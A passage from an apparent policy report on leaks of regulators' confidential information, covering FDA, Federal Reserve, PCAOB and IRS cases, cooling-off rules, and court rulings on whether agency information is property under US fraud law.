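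According to Pink Sheet's *Insider Trading By Ex-FDA Official Puts Spotlight On Current Agency Practices*, Johnston's main source was an FDA division director whom he had once mentored. He presented his calls as trade association business and asked questions that the SEC called "indirect" and "triangulating". Around the start of 2010, he learned that the FDA was moving towards approving a generic version of Lovenox, a blood thinner. Visium quadrupled its stake in Momenta, which had developed the generic, and bet against Sanofi, which made the original. Visium earned about $25 million when the FDA approved the generic that July.

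Liang also traded on this approval, buying Momenta shares three days before the announcement and making $85,428. The FDA's decision had therefore leaked both through a database and between friends, and better access logs would not have stopped the leak between friends.

In June 2016 Johnston pleaded guilty to four counts of securities and wire fraud. A Manhattan judge declined to send him to prison, according to Law360's *Ex-FDA Honcho Ducks Prison For Visium Insider Trading Plot*. He had earned far less than the fund. The SEC put his consulting fees at about $108,000, though prosecutors cited hundreds of thousands. He pleaded guilty two days before the authorities announced the charges, so he may have been cooperating with them.

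Cases like Johnston's are difficult to bring. Investigators had struggled for years to prosecute officials' leaks to investors, partly because the rules on what was confidential were unclear, according to KFF Health News' *Former FDA Official Embroiled In Insider-Trading Case Over Generic-Drug Approvals*. The later prosecution of David Blaszczak, another hedge fund consultant, also raised the question of whether such information counts as property.

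Months before the charges, senior House Republicans Fred Upton and Joseph Pitts had questioned the FDA's procedures for protecting company information, Inside Health Policy reported. They wrote again after the charges to ask what more the agency had done.

### Two officials at financial regulators

Robert Brian Thompson examined banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, where he could see stress-test results and unreleased earnings. He made about $771,678 from 69 trades between October 2020 and February 2024, according to Banking Dive. Unlike Liang, he used a personal brokerage account. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Examiner to Pay Out Insider-Trading Gains in SEC Action* (2025) named Capital One and New York Community Bancorp among the banks whose shares he traded. He claimed on his annual disclosure form that he owned no shares.

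Thompson pleaded guilty in November 2024 to insider trading and making false statements. At his sentencing in March 2025, the court considered whether a regulator deserved a harsher sentence than other first-time offenders, according to WTVR's *'How big is your house?' Judge asks while sentencing ex-Fed worker* (2025). He received two years in prison. In the SEC's civil case, which ended in July 2025, he agreed to give up more than $500,000 in trading gains.

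Japan's Financial Services Agency had borrowed a judge, Soichiro Sato, to examine documents from companies planning tender offers, which are public bids for a company's shares, usually above the market price. Anyone who knows about a bid beforehand can buy the shares cheaply. Sato bought shares in ten companies for about ¥9.52 million between April and September 2024, according to the indictment reported by The Japan Times (2025). In December, the securities watchdog filed a criminal complaint and he lost his job the same day, according to Jiji Press' *Japan SESC Files Complaint against Judge for Insider Trading*.

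Sato admitted the charge. In March 2025 the Tokyo District Court gave him a two-year prison sentence, suspended for four years, and a fine of ¥1 million. It also imposed a penalty of ¥10.2 million, which was more than he had spent on the shares. The Japan Times reported that the judge called his trading "habitual" and said it had damaged trust in the market.

### Why trading leaves a trail

Investigators detect trading on confidential information more often than other leaks because brokers record every trade. They can search for accounts that repeatedly traded just before announcements, and login records and bank transfers help them identify who controls those accounts. The same method can expose hackers who trade on stolen filings.

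A long series of well-timed trades is hard to explain as luck. If each of Liang's 28 trades had been a coin toss, the chance of getting them all right would have been about one in 268 million. The real chance was higher, since investors can partly predict FDA decisions and the SEC may have left out trades that lost money.

Detection can still take years. Thompson traded for more than three years, and Johnston was charged more than five years after his consulting ended. Someone who makes one small trade may never attract attention.

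When an official leaks files without trading, the payment may be the only evidence investigators have. Sturm's payments were evidence of a crime, but an official who gives files to a future employer may receive only a salary, which is unlikely to look suspicious.

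## How have regulated firms obtained regulators' files by hiring their staff?

At Goldman Sachs in 2014, and at the accounting firm KPMG between 2015 and 2017, an employee hired from a regulator got confidential information from a former colleague still at the regulator. Most of the information was the regulator's own work, such as examination methods, ratings and inspection plans. A firm that must pass inspections, or that sells advice on passing them, may find this more useful than a competitor's trade secrets.

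### How New York Fed documents reached Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal examined banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) for about seven years. He led the examination of a mid-sized New York bank, which the case documents call Bank A. In March 2014 the New York Fed forced him to resign for taking his work BlackBerry abroad without permission and falsifying records to suggest he had permission, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*. Goldman Sachs apparently did not know about this misconduct when it hired him.

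Bansal joined Goldman on 21 July 2014 and worked for Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director who advised banks on dealing with their regulators. Jiampietro had worked for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and deals with failed banks. Bank A was one of his main clients. In his 2013 performance review, he was told to concentrate on work that earned more money and warned against emailing regulatory orders around. These details come from OFIA's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), a ruling by a judge in the office that hears bank regulators' enforcement cases.

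The New York Fed had told Bansal in writing that he could not work on Bank A at Goldman until February 2015. He gave Goldman the notice, and Goldman assigned him to Bank A anyway, according to *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in 'revolving-door' case*. Goldman's outside lawyers had concluded that the restriction covered only direct dealings with Bank A. On Bansal's first day, Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about Bank A.

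Jason Gross, a friend of Bansal's who still worked at the New York Fed, sent confidential documents to Bansal's personal email, and Bansal forwarded them to his Goldman account. New York State's financial regulator counted about 35 documents, sent on about 20 occasions. Bansal spent less than 11 weeks at Goldman, so Gross sent him documents roughly twice a week.

### What Goldman did with the documents

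On 18 August Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of an unpublished Federal Reserve framework for judging how well banks manage risk, including the examiners' work programme and the list of items they request. Bansal called the material "highly confidential" and asked Jiampietro not to distribute it. Jiampietro agreed and replied that he would review it on a flight the next day. He later said he never opened the attachments.

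Three days later Goldman gave a presentation to another client, Bank B. The slides contained passages copied or paraphrased from the framework and from an internal Federal Reserve survey, and Jiampietro had approved a draft that included such material. According to the charges against him, published with the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist*, the New York Fed had conducted the survey of Bank A. If so, Goldman used information from one client's supervisory file to seek work from another.

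The most sensitive leak concerned Bank A's rating. Bank supervisors give each bank a confidential CAMELS rating of its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Bank A was considering a merger that would have taken it past $50 billion in assets and brought it under stricter regulation. Its existing management score could have made the merger harder to get approved, so it decided to wait for a new rating, due at a meeting with regulators on 24 September.

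On the evening before the meeting, after dinner with former colleagues, Bansal emailed Jiampietro that the management rating would not improve. The two men spoke by phone for ten minutes, and within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer and talked with him or her for an hour. The next day, Jiampietro told colleagues at Goldman about the rating and discussed how to advise the bank. The regulators were due to tell Bank A the result that day, so Goldman gained only a few hours to plan its advice. Jiampietro argued that the leak had not prompted his call and that his colleagues already knew the rating, but the judge did not find this credible.

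On 26 September Bansal emailed another confidential document to colleagues during a conference call. A Goldman partner recognised what it was and alerted the compliance department. Jiampietro told investigators that he had papers from Bansal in his office. They found a large pile on his desk, including examination reports on Bank A and enforcement actions that regulators had not made public. Goldman dismissed both men on 3 October and reported the matter to the authorities. The New York Fed dismissed Gross the same month.

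### Small fines for the individuals and large ones for the firm

Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft in November 2015 (Federal Reserve Board, 2015). Gross received probation and community service (Kass, 2016). Prosecutors wanted Bansal to go to prison, but Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein gave him two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 300 hours of community service. The judge called Bansal's motive "selfish" but described the documents as "innocuous" overall, according to Wealth Professional's *Two years' probation after man's reputation was "trashed on the internet"*.

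The Federal Reserve permanently barred Bansal from the banking industry, and Gross accepted a ban as part of his plea agreement. The SEC also barred Bansal from working with brokers and investment advisers, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*. Gorenstein thought the lost career and public shame would deter others, according to AP's *Ex-Goldman Sachs worker gets no prison time in NY theft case*.

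Goldman paid New York State $50 million in October 2015 and, for three years, gave up new consulting work that required the state's permission to see confidential supervisory information. It paid the Federal Reserve another $36.3 million in August 2016. The two payments total $86.3 million, more than 17,000 times Bansal's fine. By 2021, Goldman had also spent over $7 million on legal fees and other costs.

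The Federal Reserve Board (2016) penalised Goldman partly for weaknesses that predated Bansal. It found that the firm had lacked adequate policies and training on supervisory information since at least 2012, and had used such information in presentations to win business. It ordered Goldman to monitor employees' email, train staff every year and make the documents inaccessible. Goldman had to pay the $36.3 million penalty to the US Treasury, so none of it compensated the banks whose files had leaked.

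The case against Jiampietro lasted almost six years. In August 2016 the Federal Reserve sought a permanent ban and a $337,500 fine. A judge recommended a decision in 2017, but the Federal Reserve had to set it aside after a Supreme Court ruling in another case, and the case restarted before a different judge. Jiampietro, who denied wrongdoing, sued the Federal Reserve in 2018 over the delay, according to Reuters.

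In December 2021 the new judge found that he had committed misconduct over the August framework and the September rating. She did not decide whether he had been dishonest or had wilfully disregarded the firm's safety, one of which the Federal Reserve needed to prove to ban him. In April 2022 he agreed to a permanent ban. The announcement by the Federal Reserve Board (2022) mentions no fine.

The proceedings did not settle whether Jiampietro had asked Bansal to obtain the documents, which was the most serious allegation. The Federal Reserve's lawyers accepted that the testimony on this point was disputed. The final order, as quoted in RegReport's *Fed bars former Goldman Sachs employee over disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2022), cites Jiampietro's unauthorised use and disclosure of confidential supervisory information and his failure to address the same conduct by a subordinate.

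Part of Jiampietro's defence was that Goldman bankers routinely received supervisory information from client banks and that nobody had trained them to recognise it. He admitted receiving such information himself. The weak controls that the Federal Reserve found make his account plausible. If it is accurate, Goldman obtained regulators' files from client banks as well as by hiring an examiner.

### KPMG learned which audits would be inspected

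The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit listed companies, and its inspectors review selected audits. A firm that knows in advance which audits they will review can prepare those files with special care, so the inspectors learn little about its other work. KPMG's inspection results were among the worst of the major audit firms, according to Compliance Week, and its auditors were under pressure to improve.

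Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader at the PCAOB, joined KPMG in 2015. Prosecutors claimed that she had given the firm confidential inspection information while still at the regulator. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reported their claim that, after she moved, a former colleague sent her details of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The scheme ran until 2017, and the criminal charges followed a report by a whistleblower inside KPMG.

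Six people were convicted of federal fraud charges. Four pleaded guilty. The other two, David Middendorf, who was national managing partner for audit quality at KPMG, the firm that received the lists, and Jeffrey Wada, a former PCAOB inspections leader, were convicted in March 2019. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*.

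These sentences were much harsher than those in the Goldman case. But after a federal appeals court narrowed the definition of property under fraud law in the Blaszczak case, prosecutors conceded that they had not proved that the PCAOB's information was property, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In December 2023 the appeals court sent the cases of Middendorf and Wada back for dismissal.

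By February 2024 a New York judge was also vacating guilty pleas, according to Jarvis (2024), in *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated*. Judge Oetken vacated Holder's conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, although the Blaszczak ruling did not affect that charge. None of the six convictions survived. One defendant had already been deported because of his guilty plea, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger*. The prosecutors' concession concerned the legal status of the lists, not whether anyone had leaked them.

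### Employees who took files before leaving

Other officials have taken documents when they left. Allison Aytes analysed cross-border risks in the FDIC office that prepares for the failure of the largest banks. These banks must file resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how they could be wound down without a government rescue. A plan can show a competitor how a bank is organised and where it is vulnerable.

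In August 2015 Aytes used her office computer to search and apply for jobs, according to RegReport's *Former FDIC employee convicted of embezzling bank living will documents* (2018). American Banker's *Former FDIC analyst found guilty of stealing living will data* reported that she took several banks' living-will data the same month and resigned in September to pursue a private-sector job. Unnamed sources told American Banker that she had copied the information to a thumb drive and that the FBI searched her home after the FDIC learned of the breach.

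In December 2018 a Brooklyn jury convicted her on two counts of stealing government property, according to *Former Senior Employee at FDIC Convicted of Embezzling Confidential Documents*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. She faced up to 20 years in prison. Bansal and Gross had also admitted stealing government documents, but their charges were misdemeanours.

Jeffrey Cho, a senior analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, admitted that he stole confidential financial documents shortly before he resigned and took a new job, according to *Former Senior Analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year.

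Venkatesh Rao was leaving the Federal Reserve Board in Washington in 2019 after a poor performance evaluation. He came in over several weekends, printed more than 50 restricted documents and took them home. Some contained information the board used in its bank stress tests. Court records do not show what he intended to do with them, according to American Banker's *Ex-Fed employee admits to stealing bank stress-test data*.

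### Would cooling-off periods have prevented the leaks?

A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain work for a fixed time after they leave. Bansal was under such a restriction, but it failed. The form he signed forbade him to accept pay from Bank A or its holding company, but Goldman paid him to work on Bank A's affairs, which may have helped Goldman's lawyers read the restriction narrowly. A rule that named the client and covered all work on its behalf, including internal work, would have been harder to misread.

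Even a well-drafted restriction on Bank A would not have covered the presentation to Bank B. A cooling-off period also cannot stop a friend inside the agency from sending new documents. According to prosecutors, Holder began leaking while she still worked at the PCAOB, before any cooling-off period could have applied. A longer ban on officials joining firms they have inspected would make such arrangements less useful to the firms, but might also make it harder for agencies to recruit people with industry experience.

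### Exit checks and email controls

Agencies can review what departing employees have downloaded. The review has to include downloads made before employees gave notice, because they may take files while still planning to leave. Aytes took hers the month before she resigned. Agencies can also limit copying. Brian McCarthy, a supervisor at the Chicago bank, tried to copy about 300 files to a thumb drive and obtained 71, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois.

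Checks on what departing staff download would not have exposed Rao unless they also covered printing. They would have missed Gross because he was not leaving. He sent confidential documents to a private email address about 20 times, and the leak was discovered at Goldman. Automatic checks on outgoing email would probably have had a better chance of catching him.

### Holding the recipient liable

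People inside the receiving firms reported the leaks in both the Goldman and KPMG cases. This is a strong argument for making firms liable for using regulators' files, since a firm that risks a large fine has a reason to train its staff to recognise and report them. Goldman had no specific policy on supervisory information in 2014, and Jiampietro used this in his defence.

The Federal Reserve's rule on supervisory information already covers people who receive leaked information. Jiampietro argued that it applied only to people to whom the Federal Reserve had made the information available, and not to someone who received stolen documents. The judge rejected this because the rule forbids "any person in possession" of the information to use or disclose it without approval. Jiampietro's reading would have given a banker with stolen files more freedom to use them than one who had received them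 properly. The Federal Reserve could also enforce its rule without having to prove fraud, which was the weak point in the KPMG prosecutions.

Large penalties can discourage reporting, however. Goldman dismissed the two employees within about a week of discovering the leak and reported it, but still paid $86.3 million. Another firm might delete the documents and say nothing. Regulators could reduce this risk by promising much lower penalties to firms that report promptly, while keeping heavy ones for firms that use or hide the files.

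A recipient's liability also depends on the regulator's power over it. The Federal Reserve could act against Goldman and Jiampietro because Goldman belonged to a bank holding company that it supervised. It would have had fewer options against a consultancy or hedge fund that it did not supervise, and might have had to rely on prosecutors.

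## Is a regulator's confidential information property under fraud law?

The sentence prosecutors can seek for a leak depends heavily on whether the information counts as property. Wire fraud, which covers dishonest schemes that use phones, email or other electronic messages, carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. A securities fraud law that Congress passed in 2002, 18 U.S.C. 1348, carries up to 25. Courts applying these two fraud laws to leaks have required prosecutors to prove a scheme to obtain money or property from a victim, so an official who takes something that isn't property may have betrayed the agency without committing either crime.

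### What the Supreme Court has counted as property

For decades, lower courts let prosecutors use the fraud laws to protect interests that had little to do with property. The Supreme Court stopped this in 1987, in *McNally v. United States*. Later that year, it considered whether a newspaper's unpublished news was property.

R. Foster Winans, whose Wall Street Journal column could move share prices, told a stockbroker what the column would contain, and the broker traded before it appeared. In *Carpenter v US*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the mail and wire fraud convictions. It held that the Journal had a property right in keeping the column's schedule and contents confidential and in using them exclusively until publication. The newspaper had apparently lost no money, but the Court did not require a financial loss. Coffee (1988) objected in *Hush!* that the ruling made leaking a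 trade secret equivalent to embezzlement, which conflicted with most trade secret statutes.

In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the defendants hid information from Louisiana when they applied for licences to run video poker machines. The Court held that a licence is not the state's property before the state issues it, because the state acts as a regulator, not an owner, when it decides who gets one.

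In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fraud convictions of two appointees of Chris Christie, then governor of New Jersey. They had closed two of the three lanes serving the town of Fort Lee at the George Washington Bridge because its mayor had refused to endorse Christie, and had pretended the closure was a traffic study. The Court held that property must be the object of a fraud. The appointees had lied and abused their power, but their aim was to change a regulatory decision, and the scheme's use of some employees' paid time was only a by-product.

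In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the "right to control" theory, under which keeping accurate information from a victim took property by depriving the victim of control over a decision. The Court held that the fraud laws cover only interests that the law has long recognised as property. Confidential business information meets this test because the Court had said in *Carpenter* that it has long been recognised as property.

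Under fraud law, taking a company's confidential information counts as taking property, but changing a regulator's decision does not. *Misappropriation vs. Alteration* (Urbanczyk, 2022) examines an intermediate case, schemes to take confidential information from the government itself.

### The leaks from the Medicare agency

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the main US public health insurance programmes and decides how much Medicare pays for treatment. A cut in the payment rate for a treatment can lower the share prices of companies that provide it. David Blaszczak worked at CMS before he became a "political intelligence" consultant, advising hedge funds on upcoming government decisions. His friend Christopher Worrall stayed at the agency.

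Between 2009 and 2014, Worrall told Blaszczak about the content and timing of planned rate changes, according to *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Blaszczak passed the information to partners at Deerfield Management, a healthcare hedge fund, including Theodore Huber and Robert Olan. Deerfield then sold short the shares of companies that the planned rate cuts would hurt.

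Deerfield made more than $7 million and paid Blaszczak over $800,000 in consulting fees, according to *Four Defendants Sentenced Following Convictions At Trial For Stealing Confidential Government Information*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Blaszczak often offered to help Worrall find a well-paid private job. He also gave CMS information to a manager at Visium, which made about $330,000 from it. Visium also profited from Gordon Johnston's contacts at the FDA.

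At trial in 2018, the jury acquitted all four men of insider trading under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the usual law for such cases. That law requires prosecutors to prove that the person who gave the tip received a personal benefit. Donna Nagy, a law professor, suggests in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Supreme Court's Recent Interpretation of Wire Fraud* that the jury was probably not convinced that Worrall had received one. But the jury convicted all four of wire fraud and of converting government property, and all except Worrall of securities fraud under the 2002 law. Most of the case now depended on whether CMS's plans were property.

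The judge sentenced Huber and Olan each to three years in prison and a $1.25 million fine. Worrall received 20 months, and Blaszczak a year and a day. The judge also ordered each man to pay CMS $1,644.26 in restitution. The agency's measurable loss was far smaller than the traders' profits, and that gap became important on appeal.

### How the Justice Department changed sides

In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld the convictions by two votes to one. The court reasoned that CMS spent time and resources producing its plans and keeping them confidential, and that leaks made this work less efficient. It also held that the 2002 securities fraud law did not require proof of a personal benefit, which made it easier to convict someone of a crime under that law than to impose a civil penalty for the same tip under the 1934 Act.

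Critics thought the property ruling reached too far. *Journalists Might Be Felons for Publishing Leaked Governmental "Predecisional Information"*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed out that a reporter who cooperated with a leaker might also be guilty. In a brief summarized in NACDL's *United States v. Blaszczak*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that the ruling let an agency turn information into property merely by labelling it confidential, and that this transformed the fraud and theft laws into "official-secrets acts".

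The Supreme Court decided *Kelly* in 2020. In January 2021, at the Justice Department's request, the Court set aside the ruling in Blaszczak's case and told the Second Circuit to reconsider. The trial prosecutors wanted to argue that *Kelly* was irrelevant, according to Nagy, but the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, told them not to. The department now argued that confidential government information "typically must have economic value in the hands of the relevant government entity" to be property. On this view, CMS's plans were not property.

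Since neither side would defend the main convictions, the court appointed an outside lawyer to do so. In December 2022 it ruled for the defendants, again by two votes to one. It ordered the property charges dismissed and set aside the remaining conspiracy convictions, because the jury might have based them on the theft theory. Prosecutors could have retried those conspiracy charges, since conspiring to defraud the United States does not require a scheme to obtain property. Instead, all charges were dismissed in December 2023.

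### Did CMS lose anything it owned?

Judge Kearse, writing for the majority, argued that CMS had lost nothing it owned. After a leak, the agency can still adopt, change, delay or abandon its planned rule. Unlike the Journal, which gathered news to sell, CMS sells nothing, and the leak did not directly cost the government money. If officials who change a regulation take no property, as in *Kelly*, then people who merely learn about a regulation early cannot have taken any either. She also saw the case as essentially one of insider trading, in which the real victims were investors, and the jury had acquitted the defendants of the charges under the law that protects investors.

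Judge Sullivan's dissent relied on the difference between influencing a decision and obtaining information about it. Deerfield did not want to influence the payment rates, because its trades would make money only if CMS made the cuts as planned. CMS had the same right to keep its plans to itself until publication as the Journal had in *Carpenter*, where that right of exclusive use was the property.

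Sullivan also denied that information must be for sale to be property. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a law firm partner who had traded on a client's secret takeover plan, although neither the firm nor the client was in the business of selling such plans. Family diaries and a baby's first shoes belong to someone even though they may have no market value. Sullivan asked why fraud law should protect a manufacturer's confidential production costs for a medical device but not the government's planned payment for the same device.

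Sullivan's reading of *Kelly* is more convincing, because nobody in that case took information. The majority's emphasis on money is also hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*, but its comparison of CMS with commercial owners is harder to dismiss. A company keeps a takeover plan secret to protect its own money, whereas CMS keeps a payment rate secret mainly for public purposes, so that it can make decisions properly and treat investors fairly.

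The judges also disagreed about how far to defer to the Justice Department. The majority gave weight to the department's decision to abandon the convictions but said it had reached the same result through its own review. Sullivan replied that courts, not prosecutors, decide what criminal laws mean.

### What happened to the government-property theft law

Section 641 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to steal money or any "thing of value" belonging to the United States or its agencies, or to convert it, which means to treat it as one's own. In *United States v. Girard* (1979), the Second Circuit applied the law to confidential Drug Enforcement Administration records that identified informants. A drug dealer had tried to buy the records.

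The *Blaszczak* majority said it left *Girard* intact. It reasoned that informants' names have inherent value to the drug agency because a leak can ruin an investigation or endanger lives, whereas CMS's payment rates and announcement dates were merely regulatory. Sullivan found the distinction unconvincing, since both agencies needed secrecy to do their work. In the states that the Second Circuit covers (New York, Connecticut and Vermont), prosecutors must now show that a leaked government record has more than regulatory value.

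The change helped Allison Aytes, the former FDIC analyst in the living-wills case. The trial judge overturned the jury's verdict in October 2019, and the government appealed. In April 2021 it dropped the appeal because the Solicitor General's office saw no meaningful difference between her charges and those in Blaszczak's case. The KPMG fraud convictions were thrown out for a similar reason.

According to Security Boulevard's *The Supreme Court, Leaks and Computer Crime* (2022), Justice Department policy is that prosecutors are not supposed to bring section 641 charges against someone who takes information mainly to make it public, unless that person obtained it by wiretapping, intercepting mail, breaking in or trespassing. The policy would not protect an official who sells a file to a competitor.

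### A planned decision and a formula in the same email

Suppose a company files the formula of a new pesticide with an agency. A reviewer there accepts $50,000 from a rival company and emails the rival the formula and a draft letter showing that the agency will refuse to register the pesticide.

The letter contains the agency's own plan, so it is not property under *Blaszczak*. But the formula fits *Carpenter* better than a payment rate does, because the company created it, keeps it secret and makes money from it. The company, not the agency, would be the victim of the fraud.

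| Possible charge | Draft refusal letter | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | Not under *Blaszczak* | Possible, with the company as the victim |
| Theft of government property (section 641) | Not under *Blaszczak* | Doubtful, because the secret belongs to the company |
| Insider trading under the 1934 Act | Possible if someone trades on it | Only if someone trades and the formula would matter to investors |
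| Trade Secrets Act | Doubtful | Yes |
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | No | Probably |
| Bribery or illegal gratuity | Yes | Yes |

The theft-of-trade-secrets charge would not require prosecutors to show that the agency owned the formula. The charge comes from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which a law firm's guide, *Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*, describes as the first federal law against such theft. The law against computer hacking would probably not cover the leak of either document if the reviewer had permission to open both. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law does not cover people who misuse information they have permission to access.

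It is still uncertain whether leaking the formula would be wire fraud, because wire fraud requires deception as well as property. Winans deceived his employer, but the reviewer works for the agency and may never have promised the company anything. Prosecutors could compare the reviewer with the partner in *O'Hagan*, who owed a duty of confidence both to his firm and to the client whose information the firm held. A defence lawyer would reply that the company did not hire the agency and often had no choice about filing. *Blaszczak* does not settle this. Akin Gump, the firm of the lawyer whom the court appointed to defend the convictions, noted in *Blaszczak II* that the decision raised the question of whether its reasoning might extend to private parties' confidential information.

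Prosecutors charged Aytes with stealing from the government, and the case failed on that theory. But banks write their own living wills, so at least some of what she took probably began as the banks' confidential information. An indictment that named the banks as victims of fraud might have avoided the problem, though prosecutors would still have had to prove that she deceived someone.

Many agency documents contain both a company's confidential information and the agency's own deliberations. If a reviewer's memo quotes a company's formula and then recommends refusal, prosecutors would have a stronger property claim for the formula than for the recommendation.

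### Developments since 2022

The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Kousisis v. United States* has weakened part of *Blaszczak*. A painting company and its project manager had lied to win construction contracts from a state transportation agency. The Court upheld their wire fraud convictions, holding that the law does not require the victim to suffer an economic loss and that *Kelly* applies to schemes that target the government's regulatory power.

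Nagy argues that *Kousisis* leaves little doubt that *Blaszczak* was wrong. Deerfield aimed to make money from information, and any interference with CMS's work was incidental. *Kousisis* does undermine the *Blaszczak* majority's point that the leak cost the government no money. But the defendants in *Kousisis* obtained contract payments, which are plainly property. The Court therefore left open the main question in *Blaszczak*, whether an agency's unpublished plan is property.

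That question arose again in 2026, when prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army Special Forces soldier, with using classified information about the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. He allegedly bet about $33,000 on Polymarket, a website where people wager on future events, and made more than $404,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using intel on Maduro raid* (2026). Polymarket's chief executive said the company had flagged the bets to the government.

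On 26 October 2026 Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the charges. She held that confidential military plans can be property for wire fraud because they are valuable to the military itself, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). She followed *Girard* and distinguished *Blaszczak*. *Trial date set for US soldier in $400K Maduro prediction market case* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that in June the court tentatively set the trial for 7 December.

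The ruling suggests that judges will consider how an agency uses its confidential information. Prosecutors might now argue that a list of surprise inspections has inherent value because, like a plan for a raid, it loses its purpose if the target sees it. An unpublished payment rate or approval still looks like the information in *Blaszczak*.

Security Boulevard's *It's Not the Computer, Stupid. It's the Information in It* (2026) criticises Van Dyke's indictment for reportedly claiming that all the information he could access was government property. On that theory, even a soldier's remark about the weather could be theft. The article argues that the law should ask who may see and use information, and what duties come with it, instead of who owns it.

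Congress has already done something similar for commodities. Two of the charges against Van Dyke come from provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act specific to government information, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). One forbids federal employees and agents to trade on non-public information from their jobs, and the other forbids anyone to trade on federal information they have stolen or misappropriated. Neither would have applied to Deerfield's short sales, because the Act covers commodities and derivatives rather than ordinary shares.

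Similar provisions for company shares would close much of the gap that *Blaszczak* left. In a separate opinion in that case, Judge Walker asked Congress to look at a different problem, the mismatch between the 1934 and 2002 laws on personal benefit. Neither change would cover an official who gives a company's formula to a competitor when nobody trades shares. Congress could punish that more heavily by raising the one-year maximum sentence in the Trade Secrets Act, which requires no proof that the government owned the information.

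## What did the IRS contractor leak cost the leaker, the contractor and the government?

Under tax law, prosecutors do not have to show that leaked information is property. Section 7213 of the tax code makes it a crime to disclose tax returns without authority, and it covers contractors, most of whom the Trade Secrets Act does not reach. Section 7431 lets taxpayers sue for damages. Charles Littlejohn's leak from the IRS has led to cases under both sections.

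### How Littlejohn took the records

Littlejohn had worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that serves the IRS. In 2017 he asked to return because he wanted President Donald Trump's tax returns and the job would give him access to IRS systems, Rizzo reported in *Ex-IRS contractor who leaked Trump’s tax returns sentenced to 5 years*.

He studied the IRS's systems and found ways around their controls. He used broad search terms to hide his purpose, because a search for Trump's name might have attracted attention. The IRS could also block large downloads, so in November 2018 he sent the data to a private website he had set up. He then copied the files to his own devices, including an iPod.

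Between August and October 2019, Littlejohn gave Trump's records to a reporter at The New York Times, and he later helped the reporter analyse them. The newspaper began publishing articles about them in September 2020. According to the Department of Justice, in July and August 2020 Littlejohn also took the records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans, again by uploading them to a private website. In November 2020 he gave these to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, which published about 50 articles.

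Littlejohn destroyed much of the evidence. He deleted almost all the files in his profile on his IRS laptop and cancelled the website's registration. He also destroyed the virtual machines (simulated computers) he had used, in one case minutes after stealing a data set.

The leaker's method still worked about 20 months after he first used it, so the IRS had probably not noticed the first theft. The newspaper articles showed that someone had leaked the records but not who. Kelcy Warren, a pipeline executive whose records were in the ProPublica leak, said he learned of the criminal charges on 29 September 2023, nearly five years after the first theft and three years after the first article.

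### Why the number of victims kept growing

Littlejohn stole the tax information of about 7,600 people and 600 entities for the ProPublica leak, according to the federal appeals court in Washington in *United States of America v. Charles Edward Littlejohn*. The IRS, however, first put the total at more than 70,000 taxpayers and later raised it to more than 405,000, 89% of them businesses, according to The Tax Adviser's *Court allows Sec. 7431 tax information disclosure claim to go forward*.

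ProPublica says it obtained the returns of the top 0.001% of individuals by income, and that other entities appear only where they are related to those people. A partnership might therefore be on the IRS's list because a billionaire had invested in it. This probably explains most of the difference between the two counts, but not all of it. If 11% of the affected taxpayers were not businesses, they would still number about 45,000, far more than 7,600.

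A company's information can therefore leak through someone else's file. The owners of a small partnership may have had no reason to expect a thief seeking one investor's returns to take their data too.

### One charge and a five-year sentence

In October 2023 Littlejohn pleaded guilty to one count of disclosing tax returns and return information, which carries up to five years in prison. The day before the hearing, Judge Ana Reyes told the lawyers privately that she was "perplexed" by the government's decision not to bring several charges with a higher possible sentence.

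Federal judges start from a range in the sentencing guidelines and may go above or below it. Reyes first raised Littlejohn's range to 12 to 18 months because he had disclosed the tax information of so many people, and Littlejohn accepted that increase. His lawyers asked for 8 to 18 months, and the government asked for five years.

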